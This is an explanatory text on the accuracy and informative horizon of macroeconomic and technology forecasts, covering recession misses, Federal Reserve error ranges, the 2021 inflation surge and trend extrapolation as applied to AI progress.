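Shared errors limit the gain from averaging more forecasts. Suppose *k* forecasters have the same RMSE and no bias, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The RMSE of their average forecast is the individual RMSE multiplied by √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) ÷ *k*). With six forecasters and independent errors, the multiplier is 0.41, so averaging removes more than half of the RMSE. With a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.96, and even an unlimited number of forecasters would lower it only to 0.95.

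In March 2021, the median member of the Federal Open Market Committee expected prices to rise by 2.4% over the year, and the average Blue Chip forecast was 2.3%. The Federal Reserve later compared the two sets of forecasts for March, June, September and December and they were never more than 0.2 points apart. By December they had risen to 5.3% and 5.2%. Both March forecasts were about 3 points too low, and comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error.

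Forecasters make similar predictions for several reasons. They use the same data and all treat the past as a guide, so when the economy responds to a shock in an unusual way, they are all wrong in the same direction. Public institutions also see the private surveys before they publish, and may move their own forecasts towards the consensus. AI forecasters who extend the same few trend lines probably have the same problem, in which case a narrow spread of opinion among them would be little help in judging how wrong they might be.

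### Recessions

Forecasters make their largest errors in recessions. An and colleagues collected private and IMF forecasts of annual GDP growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12%. The table shows how many of these recessions the average private forecast missed, meaning it still predicted growth, and the average error.

| When economists made the forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average error in recession years (points) |
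|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | −5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | −4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | −2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | −0.4 |

The IMF's record was almost the same, missing 147 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before. In an earlier count, Ahir and Loungani (2014) found that private forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the preceding year. The forecasters then predicted eight recessions for 2010, of which three happened, and again largely failed to predict the recessions of 2011 and 2012.

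Even good forecasters would produce part of this record. If we pick out the years with the worst outcomes, the forecasts for those years will have been too high, however good the forecasters were. And if recessions happen in 12% of years, an economist who publishes the most likely outcome should nearly always predict growth. The same economist may sensibly put the probability of recession at 12%, but a single growth number can't show that. False alarms were correspondingly rare. In April of the year before, the average private forecast was for a recession 13 times, and 5 of those recessions happened.

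The slow revisions are harder to excuse. If forecasters used new information fully, nobody could predict the next change in a forecast from the last one. An and colleagues found that when private forecasters cut their growth forecast by one point between October and April, they cut it by another 0.35 points, on average, by the following October. The economist William Nordhaus had described this habit in 1987 as breaking bad news to ourselves slowly. In recession years the pattern was too weak for An and colleagues to detect, so slow revision alone doesn't explain the misses.

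Forecasters may also have poor incentives, since wrongly predicting a recession could hurt their reputation more than a correct call would help it. But they miss booms as well. Forecasts made in December of a boom year were still about 1.5 percentage points below actual growth, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that the errors come more from missing information than from poor incentives. Recessions without a currency or debt crisis were no easier to foresee than recessions with one.

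### Error ranges from calm years

The Federal Reserve published the first version of its error ranges in November 2007, a month before the worst US recession in decades began. The method came from *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2007), which measured the errors of forecasts published from 1986 to 2006. Economists call that period the Great Moderation because growth and inflation were so steady.

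As an illustration, they put their ranges around the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from that August. Growth in 2009 would have about a 70% chance of falling between 1.8% and 4.6%, and average unemployment a similar chance of falling between 3.8% and 5.8%. The US economy shrank by 2.8% that year. The growth forecast's error was −6.0 points, more than four times the RMSE of 1.4.

In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, Potter (2011) applied the same kind of range to forecasts by the New York Fed, where he worked. In October 2007, its staff expected growth of 2.6% in 2008, and past errors implied a range of plus or minus 1.3 points. The outcome was −3.3%. In April 2008, they forecast unemployment at the end of 2009 with a range of plus or minus 0.7 points. Their forecast was 4.4 points too low, which meant over 6 million more people were out of work than they expected. If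 errors followed a normal distribution of that width, a miss this large would happen less than once in 500 million forecasts, so it is sensible to conclude that the distribution was wrong.

Part of the growth error came from data revisions, since the first estimates for 2008 were only mildly negative. Potter therefore considers unemployment the fairer measure, because the government barely revises it.

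Using a longer window would have widened the range, but not enough to cover the New York Fed's miss of 5.9 points. Federal Reserve staff forecasts of growth had RMSEs about 60% larger from the late 1960s to 1984 than afterwards, and widening the range of 1.3 points by 60% gives about 2.1. Reifschneider and Tulip left out the earlier years because the economy seemed to have changed, and they warned that the calm might not last. They were right about both, but anyone who took the ranges literally would still have underestimated how large the errors could be.

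Adding judgement to the ranges wouldn't have closed the gap either. New York Fed staff considered the outlook risky throughout the period, but until autumn 2008 they put the chance of a recession as deep as the one that followed at no more than 15%.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation forecast errors stayed near their historical size through the financial crisis, but the 2021 error was much larger. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) gave error ranges for consumer prices of plus or minus 0.9 points for 2021, 1.0 for 2022 and 0.9 for 2023. The median committee member's March 2021 forecast missed that year's inflation by about three times the 0.9 points given for 2021.

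The IMF's inflation forecasts for 2021 and 2022 had large errors almost everywhere. *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) examined the forecasts made each January. The average error worldwide was +1.7 percentage points in 2021 and +3.2 points in 2022, compared with −0.1 points from 2010 to 2019. The RMSE was 2.5 times its 2010–2019 level in 2021 and 5 times that level in 2022. Many countries had not yet published inflation for 2022, so the figures for that year measure how far the IMF raised its forecast between January and October.

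Buiter and Rahbari (2024) argue that forecasting had not obviously become worse. Changes in annual inflation were 2.6 times as large in 2021 as in 2010 to 2019, and 7.1 times as large in 2022. The IMF's forecast errors also grew a lot, but proportionally no more than these changes did. The change in inflation is exactly the error of a rule that predicts no change, so the comparison is close to one with a benchmark forecast.

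It is still unclear whether forecasters could have done better with what they knew. Koch and Noureldin found four factors that could, in hindsight, explain the 2021 errors for core inflation, which excludes food and energy: demand recovered faster than expected, supply chains were clogged, households had switched from services to goods, and workers were scarce. But governments had announced their pandemic spending packages in 2020, so forecasters could in principle have used that information. Among advanced economies, those with larger packages had larger errors in 2021. This correlation depends heavily on Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, so it is suggestive at best.

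The IMF was again slow to revise its forecasts as inflation data came in, and the San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) reports that the Federal Reserve committee was slow too. By 2023, forecasters were revising their inflation forecasts down almost as fast as they had revised them up.

The effects on budgets lasted longer. In its 2026 evaluation report, the UK's OBR attributes much of its forecast errors for the financial year 2024–25 to unexpected shocks, above all the energy shock of 2022.

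### Shifts in productivity growth

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the macroeconomic quantity most directly relevant to forecasting AI's economic effects. Since the early 1990s, a period that includes the arrival of the internet, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked participants to predict average productivity growth over the next ten years. Kishor compared these predictions with actual growth in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*

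From 1992 to 1998, the survey's forecast for growth in output per hour over the next ten years stayed at 1.5% a year. Actual growth was between 2.1% and 2.7%, an error of +0.6 to +1.2 points. Forecasters raised their estimates as the boom became visible, and their forecast reached 2.5% by 2004, just as the boom was ending. Growth over the next ten years was 1.3% a year, an error of −1.2 points. Over ten years, an error of that size compounds to a difference of roughly 12% in output per hour.

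Kishor attributes much of the first miss to the data available at the time. In February 1997, official figures put productivity growth over the previous ten years at only 0.7% a year, so a forecast of 1.5% was optimistic. The first estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8%, and years of revisions, including the decision to count software as investment, raised it to 2.7%. Forecasters therefore couldn't extrapolate the boom from the data they had. The second miss is harder to blame on revisions. Together, the two misses suggest that forecasters follow the recent past closely and so are late at turning points. But the record covers only about three decades, so it contains only about three ten-year periods that don't overlap.

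UK forecast errors have mostly been in the same direction. In *Navigating in the fog*, the think tank IPPR concedes that the OBR's productivity forecast has often been too optimistic, though it partly blames austerity, low investment and the pandemic, and it argued against a downgrade. The OBR downgraded the forecast anyway in November 2025. *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* (Moore) reports that the OBR now expects trend productivity growth of 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030. Forecasters can't know whether a run of errors in the same direction reflects bad luck or a structural break, and either mistake has serious consequences.

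US forecasters face the question again with AI. The median ten-year forecast fell to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and had risen to 1.8% by early 2026. That figure is too low if the pattern of the 1990s repeats, but forecasters in 2004 were also responding to a real technology boom, and their forecasts were too high.

### Have the errors shrunk?

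Forecast errors might have become smaller, since forecasters have had decades of published errors to learn from. The table compares errors over three overlapping periods. It gives RMSEs, in percentage points, for forecasts made around the middle of one year for the following year. The first two rows come from Reifschneider and Tulip's papers, and the third comes from the ranges the Federal Reserve published in July 2026. The calculations differ slightly, for instance in which version of GDP counts as the outcome.

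| Period | GDP growth | Unemployment | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2006 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1996–2015 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2006–2025 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

None of the three quantities has become easier to forecast. The one clear improvement came earlier, in the mid-1980s. Growth errors fell then, and the Federal Reserve staff's one-year inflation errors were two and a half times larger from 1968 to 1984 than over the following two decades.

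Better forecasting is unlikely to explain that improvement. Errors fell within a few years, at about the same time as the economy became less volatile, showed no clear trend for two decades, and rose again when that stability ended. If economists had been steadily learning to forecast better, errors would have shrunk gradually. Better monetary policy may have caused some of the stability, and economists would deserve credit for that, but it would not mean their forecasting had improved.

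Forecasts made at the start of a year were about as inaccurate in 1996–2015 as in 1986–2006, relative to how much growth varied. Their RMSE was about 90% of the standard deviation of growth in both periods. Forecasters may have improved while the economy became harder to predict, since the two later periods include a financial crisis and the last also includes a pandemic. We can't tell from these figures whether publishing errors helped, because nobody knows how large the errors would have been if they had not been published.

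Abrupt changes in the size of errors also limit how error ranges can be used. Reifschneider and Tulip concluded in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* that the ranges are best used to illustrate that the future is uncertain, and that using them to estimate the probability of a specific event is problematic.

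## How far ahead do macroeconomic forecasts carry information?

Errors in forecasts of US growth level off at about 2 percentage points at horizons of about a year, because forecasters have no useful information about growth further ahead. Forecasting average growth every time would produce errors of about the same size.

The informative horizon is the furthest ahead that a forecast still beats the historical average of its target. Estimates for growth and inflation in rich countries run from one quarter to more than three years. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the forecasters were predicting, since quarterly growth, yearly growth and the level of unemployment behave very differently.

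### Measuring the information in a forecast

Suppose a country's yearly growth averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A forecaster who knows only this can say 2% every year. The mean squared error (MSE) will be 1.8², or 3.24, which is the variance of growth. A forecast is uninformative once its MSE reaches that variance. The usual measure compares the two:

R²(h) = 1 − MSE(h) ÷ variance of the target

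Here h is the forecast horizon. R² is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as predicting the average, and negative for worse ones. Negative values are common because a forecaster who reacts to every piece of news can easily do worse than one who ignores all of it.

The economist Henri Theil had proposed a related measure in 1958, the inequality coefficient U, which is the forecaster's RMSE divided by that of a naive forecast. A forecast has no value by this measure once U reaches 1. For the invented forecaster of AI adoption, U is 0.62 against the no-change rule. If the naive forecast is the historical average, R² equals 1 − U². With any other naive forecast, a forecast can have value by one measure but not the other.

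Growth usually drifts back towards its average after a good or bad quarter. Suppose half of any gap from the average carries over into the next quarter (a persistence of 0.5) and a random shock is added. If growth is now 2 points above average, the best forecast is 1 point above average for next quarter, 0.5 for the quarter after, and 0.125 for a year ahead. The best forecast's errors are uncorrelated with the forecast itself, so the variance of growth is the sum of their variances. R² is the forecast's share of the variance of growth, which is 0.5 raised to the power 2h for a forecast h quarters ahead.

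| Quarters ahead | Share of today's gap that remains | R² | RMSE as a share of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.998 |

This forecaster knows exactly how the series works and where it stands today, so nobody could do better. But the forecaster's RMSE is only 13% smaller than that of always forecasting the average one quarter ahead, and only 0.2% smaller a year ahead. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) estimated the persistence of US GDP growth at 0.42 for 1996 to 2016. That would make R² 0.18 one quarter ahead, 0.03 at two quarters and 0.001 at four.

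Good forecasts should therefore vary less as the horizon lengthens and eventually settle at the average, and real ones mostly do. In 2016, the longer-range survey forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3%, close to the 2.27% average over the period Breitung and Knüppel studied. People can mistake this steadiness for reliability. In June 2024 Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), partly justified an interest rate cut by noting that the bank's last few projections for inflation in late 2025 had differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Conrad and Enders reply in *The limits of the ECB's inflation projections* that forecasts made six to nine quarters ahead barely move because they are close to the average, and that uncertainty at those horizons is near its maximum. From 2001 to early 2024, the ECB's projections explained 92% of the variation in inflation one quarter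 ahead, 10% at four quarters and less than 10% at eight.

### Where the information runs out

In the worked example, the informative horizon is infinite, because a trace of today's gap always remains. In practice, we need to know how far ahead real forecasts contain detectable information. Breitung and Knüppel designed two statistical tests for this and applied them to the average forecasts that Consensus Economics collects each quarter. The forecasts cover the United States, the euro area, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada and France, for the current quarter and up to six quarters ahead. The sample runs from the third quarter of 1996 to the first quarter of 2016, which gives at most 79 forecasts per horizon and only 48 for most euro area series. Breitung and Knüppel used the second published figure as the outcome.

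One test, which we call the error test, compares the MSE with the variance of the outcomes. It adapts the Diebold-Mariano test for comparing two forecasters. The original version works badly here because an uninformative forecast is nearly identical to the historical average it is compared with. In simulations with 50 forecasts and a modest real signal, the original detected the signal 12% of the time, and the new tests at least 44% of the time.

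The correlation test asks only whether outcomes tend to be higher when forecasts are higher. It can give a different answer because R² has three parts, which Conrad, Enders and Müller (2025), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*, use to diagnose weak forecasts:

R² = r² − (r − s_f ÷ s_y)² − (bias ÷ s_y)²

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and s_f and s_y are their standard deviations. The middle term penalizes forecasts that move too much or too little, and the last penalizes bias. For example, forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 should vary half as much as the outcomes, which makes the middle term zero. If such forecasts are always 1 point too high and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.8, R² is 0.25 − 0 − 0.31, or −0.06. These forecasts look worthless on the error test, but subtracting 1 point from each would raise R² to 0.25.

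Both tests start from the assumption that a forecast is uninformative. Breitung and Knüppel began with the current quarter and moved ahead one quarter at a time until they could not reject that assumption at the 5% level. The informative horizon is the last quarter for which they could reject it. The table gives the median horizon across economies, in quarters, with the range in brackets. An entry of −1 means that they could not reject the assumption even for the current quarter.

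| Quantity | Error test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth on the previous quarter | 1.5 (1 to 3) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Consumer price inflation over the past year | 3 (2 to 5) | 3 (3 to 4) |
| Growth in household spending on the previous quarter | 0.5 (−1 to 3) | 3 (0 to 5) |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 2 (0 to 3) | 2 (0 to 6) |

A typical growth forecast made in June carries detectable information about the quarter that ends in December, but none about the following spring. The two tests give different results for household spending, probably because the forecasts are biased. In the UK, for example, spending forecasts failed the error test even for the current quarter but passed the correlation test up to three quarters ahead.

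The inflation figure looks better than the growth figure, but it reflects very little foresight. Yearly inflation three quarters from now covers the current quarter and the next three, and forecasters already know something about the current quarter. If quarterly inflation rates were independent of one another, and a forecaster knew the current quarter's rate exactly and nothing about later ones, R² for yearly inflation would still be 0.75 one quarter ahead, 0.5 at two quarters, 0.25 at three and zero at four. Breitung and Knüppel therefore expected a horizon of at least three quarters from this arithmetic alone, and they found a horizon of three.

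Conrad, Enders and Müller found that the ECB's inflation projections are unbiased and efficient, meaning that they move by the right amount on average, but uninformative beyond three quarters. This is awkward for the ECB because it aims to bring inflation to its target over roughly two years and relies on its forecasts to judge whether it will.

### Errors compared with ordinary variation

The Federal Reserve's error tables lead to a similar conclusion without special tests. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* compares the RMSEs with each quantity's standard deviation from 1996 to 2015, which was 1.8 points for GDP growth, 1.8 for unemployment, 1.0 for consumer price inflation and 2.2 for the interest rate on three-month government debt. Growth errors of about 2 points are larger than the standard deviation of growth. The table below converts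 the RMSEs of forecasts made in the fourth quarter into R². The figures are approximate because the standard deviations are rounded.

| Quantity | Same year | Next year | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Three-month interest rate | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

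Most of the R² of 0.8 for same-year growth is also arithmetic. If quarterly growth rates were independent, knowing the first three quarters would give an R² of 0.75 without any ability to predict the fourth.

A negative R² means that the average would have been a better forecast, but forecasters couldn't have published it, because nobody in 1996 knew what growth would average over the next twenty years. Reifschneider and Tulip acknowledge this problem, but point out that Tulip had obtained similar results in 2009 with averages calculated only from earlier data. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) also finds that an average estimated from past data usually does only slightly worse than the true one. In the 2021 version of *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel added a test against an average updated as each new figure arrived, and still concluded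 that the forecasts were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. Hindsight explains some of the negative values, but the forecasts show little more skill when compared with averages available at the time.

Unemployment and interest rates stay predictable for longer because they are levels, which change slowly. If unemployment is 9% today, it will almost certainly be above its average next year, so the historical average is an easy benchmark to beat, and a no-change forecast is a much harder one. Breitung and Knüppel avoided the problem of the easy benchmark by testing forecasts of the change in interest rates, which carried information only about two quarters ahead. Forecasts of the level of the same rate have an R² of about 0.2 two years ahead.

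### Why some studies find longer horizons

Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, concluded that forecasts of annual GDP growth have value up to about 18 months ahead, compared with two quarters for forecasts of quarterly growth. They used monthly Consensus Economics forecasts for 18 developed countries from 1989 to 2004. Private economists first forecast a year's growth in January of the previous year, 24 months before the target year ends, and update the forecast every month until December of the target year.

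In most of the countries, forecasts made 18 or more months ahead were about as inaccurate as the very first ones. They started to improve at roughly 18 months, and improved fastest between 13 and 10 months before the end of the target year. The 18-month figure does not mean that forecasts beat the historical average from then on.

This timing is more consistent with the shorter horizon for quarterly growth than it first appears. Annual growth here compares the average level of GDP in one year with the average in the year before, so it depends on growth during both years. It is approximately a weighted average of seven quarterly growth rates, from the second quarter of the previous year to the fourth quarter of the target year, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first of these quarters ends 18 months before the end of the target year. Again assuming independent quarters, a forecaster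 who knew everything about the previous year and nothing about the target year would have an R² of 14/44, or 0.32. Much of the apparent long horizon for annual growth therefore comes from data that forecasters already have.

Isiklar and Lahiri also calculated Theil's U, using the previous year's growth as the naive forecast. At 24 months, U was below 1 only for Canada, Denmark, Germany and the US. At 12 months, it was below 1 everywhere except Ireland and Portugal, and the US figure had fallen from 0.96 to 0.64. The naive forecast has an advantage at 24 months, because forecasters don't yet know the previous year's growth. But it can also be easy to beat. If growth in one year were unrelated to growth in the year before, the naive forecast would have twice the MSE of the average, and always forecasting the average would give a U of about 0.71. A U of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence of forecasting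 skill.

*How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (Galbraith and Tkacz, 2007) reports the longest horizons. It tested statistical models instead of surveys. Some models used only a series' own past, and others drew on as many as 229 economic series for the US and Canada from 1969 to 2004. The paper measured forecast content, another name for R², and recorded where it fell below 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. For quarterly GDP growth, R² stayed above 0.02 for only two quarters. US industrial production growth was unpredictable after one month. But for inflation and the twelve-month real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation), R² was still above 0.10 at 36 months, the longest horizon tested for monthly data.

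Galbraith and Tkacz warn that the inflation result may be exaggerated. Inflation was much higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. If its average shifted, a model that simply predicted inflation near its recent low level would beat an average that includes the 1970s, at almost any horizon. Breitung and Knüppel's sample starts after that shift, which probably explains much of the difference between the three-year and three-quarter horizons. When a series' average shifts, a long horizon is evidence of the shift but only weak evidence that anyone can forecast the ups and downs around the average.

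Galbraith and Tkacz reviewed about 80 published forecasting studies and found that many went well beyond the horizons over which they had estimated that forecasts carry information. The median US study of GDP forecast up to eight quarters ahead, and the longest up to forty. By contrast, weather forecasters usually publish daily temperatures for no more than about seven days ahead, and if asked about a date a year away, they would give the historical average temperature for that date.

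### How pessimistic should we be?

The estimated horizons may be too short because the tests can miss real information. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a series with a persistence of 0.42, like US growth, in which every forecast contains at least a trace of information. The tests most often put the informative horizon at one quarter, and they reached four quarters or more in only 1% to 3% of simulations. But the R² of this series at four quarters is 0.001, so the information they missed there had almost no practical value. In another simulation, the true R² one quarter ahead was 0.04, which would count as high for stock returns and could be worth a lot of money. With 50 forecasts, the tests missed it between half and two-thirds of the time. The error test can also find information in worthless forecasts, which happens about 10% of the time in samples of realistic size instead of the intended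 5%. The estimated horizons could therefore be off by a quarter or two in either direction, but any information the tests missed at two or three years would have to be weak.

The limit might also lie with the forecasters rather than the economy. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports that the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters for growth three quarters ahead was never negative between 1970 and 2016, a period with at least six US recessions. This could be because three quarters is near or beyond the informative horizon, where the best forecast is close to average growth, which is positive. It could also be because economists are bad at predicting recessions. Breitung and Knüppel concede that their horizons apply only to the forecasts they tested, and that a method using more information might give informative forecasts further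 ahead.

Some recent evidence suggests that the limit changes from one period to another. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares forecasts that use a broad set of economic data with forecasts that use only past inflation, at horizons of up to 24 months. From 2015 to 2019, the extra data made the forecasts worse at every horizon. From 2020 to 2024, they helped most at the longest horizons, where they reduced the average error by about 27%. However, neither kind of forecast predicted the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 a year ahead, and being more accurate than another model at 24 months does not establish that a forecast is more accurate than the historical average.

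Forecasts can even carry little information because policy is succeeding. If a central bank controlled inflation so well that it always equalled the target plus a random shock, the target would be the best possible forecast at every horizon. R² would be zero even one quarter ahead, but the errors would be small. Conrad and Enders make this argument about the ECB, and it is a good reason to publish the RMSE alongside R². They also found that the professional forecasters surveyed in the euro area did no better than the ECB, so the ECB's staff weren't missing something that others could see.

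Forecasters can predict further ahead when governments announce their plans. Japan's government announced well in advance that it would raise value-added tax, a kind of sales tax, from 3% to 5% in 1997 and from 5% to 8% in 2014. A tax rise pushes up prices on a known date, and households bring purchases forward to avoid it. Breitung and Knüppel excluded the quarters affected by such tax changes in Japan and the UK from their main results. When they included those quarters, Japanese inflation forecasts were informative up to at least six quarters ahead, the longest horizon in the survey, and so were forecasts of household spending in both countries. UK inflation forecasts didn't improve. A few large, foreseeable movements can produce such a result, so it isn't evidence that forecasters did better in ordinary quarters. Data centres that companies have already started to build may help AI forecasters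 in a similar way.

The historical average is itself a useful forecast. A finance ministry planning a budget three years ahead needs some figure for growth, and an average of 2% with a standard deviation of 1.8 implies about a 70% chance of growth between 0.2% and 3.8% in a given year. That range is wide, but it still narrows the possibilities. Galbraith and Tkacz suggest that anyone who publishes forecasts beyond the informative horizon should admit how little information they contain and refer readers to the historical average.

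That advice depends on the average staying the same, and forecasters seem to have some ability to notice when it changes. Isiklar and Lahiri found that economists' first forecasts for Ireland moved up over the 1990s as the country boomed, and those for Japan moved down as it stagnated. In most cases, the forecasts were more accurate than the average growth rate of the previous ten years at every horizon, including 24 months. This is the best evidence in these studies that long-range growth forecasts contain information. They seem to provide a better estimate of the current average, but hardly any information about which years will be good or bad.

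## Do the same limits apply to quantities that grow exponentially?

Predicting that inflation will equal its historical average works tolerably well because inflation tends to return to that average. The computing power that companies use to train AI systems, the cost of computing and the length of task that an AI agent can complete don't return to an average. They grow or shrink by a large percentage every year. If one of them has doubled every year for ten years, its average over those years is only a tenth of next year's value, so anyone who notices the trend will beat the historical average at any horizon. The informative horizon, which was a few quarters for GDP growth, is then unlimited, and beating the average is no evidence of skill.

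The level of US GDP also follows a trend, and predicting that the economy will be larger in ten years does not require a model. Like economists, AI forecasters may have trouble predicting which years will be better or worse than usual. But growth of 2% a year adds up to 22% over a decade, while a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold. Much of what people want to know about AI depends on this accumulated growth. For such quantities, the useful questions are how large the forecast error becomes and how large it can be before it changes a decision.

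### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the error for forecasts that extend a trend. They generalise Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

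Here y(t) is the logarithm of the quantity in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n(t) is that year's noise, with standard deviation K. With logarithms to base 2, μ and K are measured in doublings. Each year's noise has a permanent effect, so if progress falls half a doubling short this year, the series continues from the lower level.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and adds that average τ times to the latest value. The forecast error has two parts:

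error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the next τ years of noise

The noise in different years is independent, so its variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The two parts come from different years and are also independent, which gives:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

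At short horizons, most of the error comes from noise. Once the horizon τ exceeds m, most of it comes from using the wrong growth rate, and the error then grows almost in proportion to τ.

Suppose a quantity doubles once a year on average, K is 0.5 doublings, and the forecaster has five yearly changes to learn from. The last column gives the range that would contain the outcome about 70% of the time.

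| Years ahead | Forecast growth | Typical error in doublings | Typical error as a factor | 70% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 2.9 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 1.6 | 3 | 11 to 96 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 2.7 | 7 | 150 to 6,800 times |

A K of 0.5 is realistic for computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond's estimates, converted into doublings, are 0.35 for transistors, 0.46 for hard disks and 0.55 for memory chips.

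A forecast with a typical error of a factor of 7 is useless for some purposes but not for others. A company that needs to know the level five years ahead to within 50% has only about a 29% chance of getting it from this forecast. But a regulator may only need to know whether the quantity will grow at least a hundredfold in ten years, and the same method puts the probability of that at nearly 90%. The formula also shows how far ahead a decision-maker can look. In this example, the limit is 2.6 years if a typical error of a factor of 2 is tolerable, and 12.6 years if a factor of 10 is.

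### How many years early or late?

People often ask when AI will reach some level rather than what level it will reach by some date. Dividing the error in doublings by the number of doublings per year gives the error in years. In the example, a typical error of 1.6 doublings at five years makes the forecast date about 1.6 years too early or too late. At ten years, the typical timing error is about 2.7 years.

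The conversion is rough, because the same size of error in the growth rate can make a date much later than it can make it earlier. Suppose we expect to reach some threshold in ten years at one doubling a year. If the true rate is 1.5 doublings a year, we get there in 6.7 years, 3.3 years early. If the true rate is 0.5, we get there in 20 years, 10 years late.

The same error in doublings is a smaller error in time when progress is fast. For a quantity that doubles every four months, 1.6 doublings is only about half a year. But faster technologies tend to be noisier. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K increases by about 0.76 for every unit of yearly improvement, so for a fast technology K is roughly 0.8 times the drift. If that ratio also held for AI, the typical timing error five years ahead, with m = 5, would be about 2.5 years whether the quantity doubled every year or every four months. The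 fastest technology in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, so applying the ratio to AI task lengths is an extrapolation.

### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data up to a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data.

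The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that good years tend to follow good years, so the noise doesn't cancel out as quickly as independent noise would. When they carried 63% of each year's shock over into the next year's change, the predictions matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. With this correction, the typical error in the invented example rises to a factor of 4 at five years and 12 at ten. However, the fit is good partly because they chose the 63% to match these same errors. Estimating it directly from the cost records gave about 25%.

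The choice of technologies probably also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of its cost in the US were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. So the hindcasts are better evidence about technologies that already have a record of improvement. That record is much longer for computing hardware than for the length of task an AI agent can complete.

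They used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had fallen by about 10% a year. They had data on 33 yearly changes, with K at 0.15 in natural logarithms. Their formula implies a median price of about $0.15 in 2030 and a 70% range of roughly $0.05 to $0.42. They put the probability that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The range is wide, but the forecast would have helped anyone choosing between solar power and a technology with steady costs.

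Simple extrapolation has also forecast technology costs better than experts have. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. The models assumed that costs fall either with time (Moore's law) or with the amount deployed (Wright's law). Their median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the actual costs more often. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying given that the experts had done worse on past forecasts.

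But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast, though they couldn't distinguish the difference from chance up to 11 years ahead. We therefore can't correct an AI forecast by assuming that extrapolations always underestimate or always overestimate progress. The six energy technologies also provide fewer than six independent tests, because the same policies affected several of them and all the forecasts were judged on costs in a single year.

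For AI, extrapolating the trend is a good benchmark forecast. Experts who expect something different may be right, but their forecasts should have to be more accurate than the benchmark.

### Uncertainty about growth over many decades

The formula assumes that the drift is fixed, so it can eventually be learned from more data. Dividing the error by the horizon gives the error in average yearly growth, K√(1/τ + 1/m), which shrinks as the horizon and the record get longer. If K is 1.8 points (the standard deviation of US GDP growth) and the horizon and the record are both 90 years, the error in average growth is only about 0.27 points.

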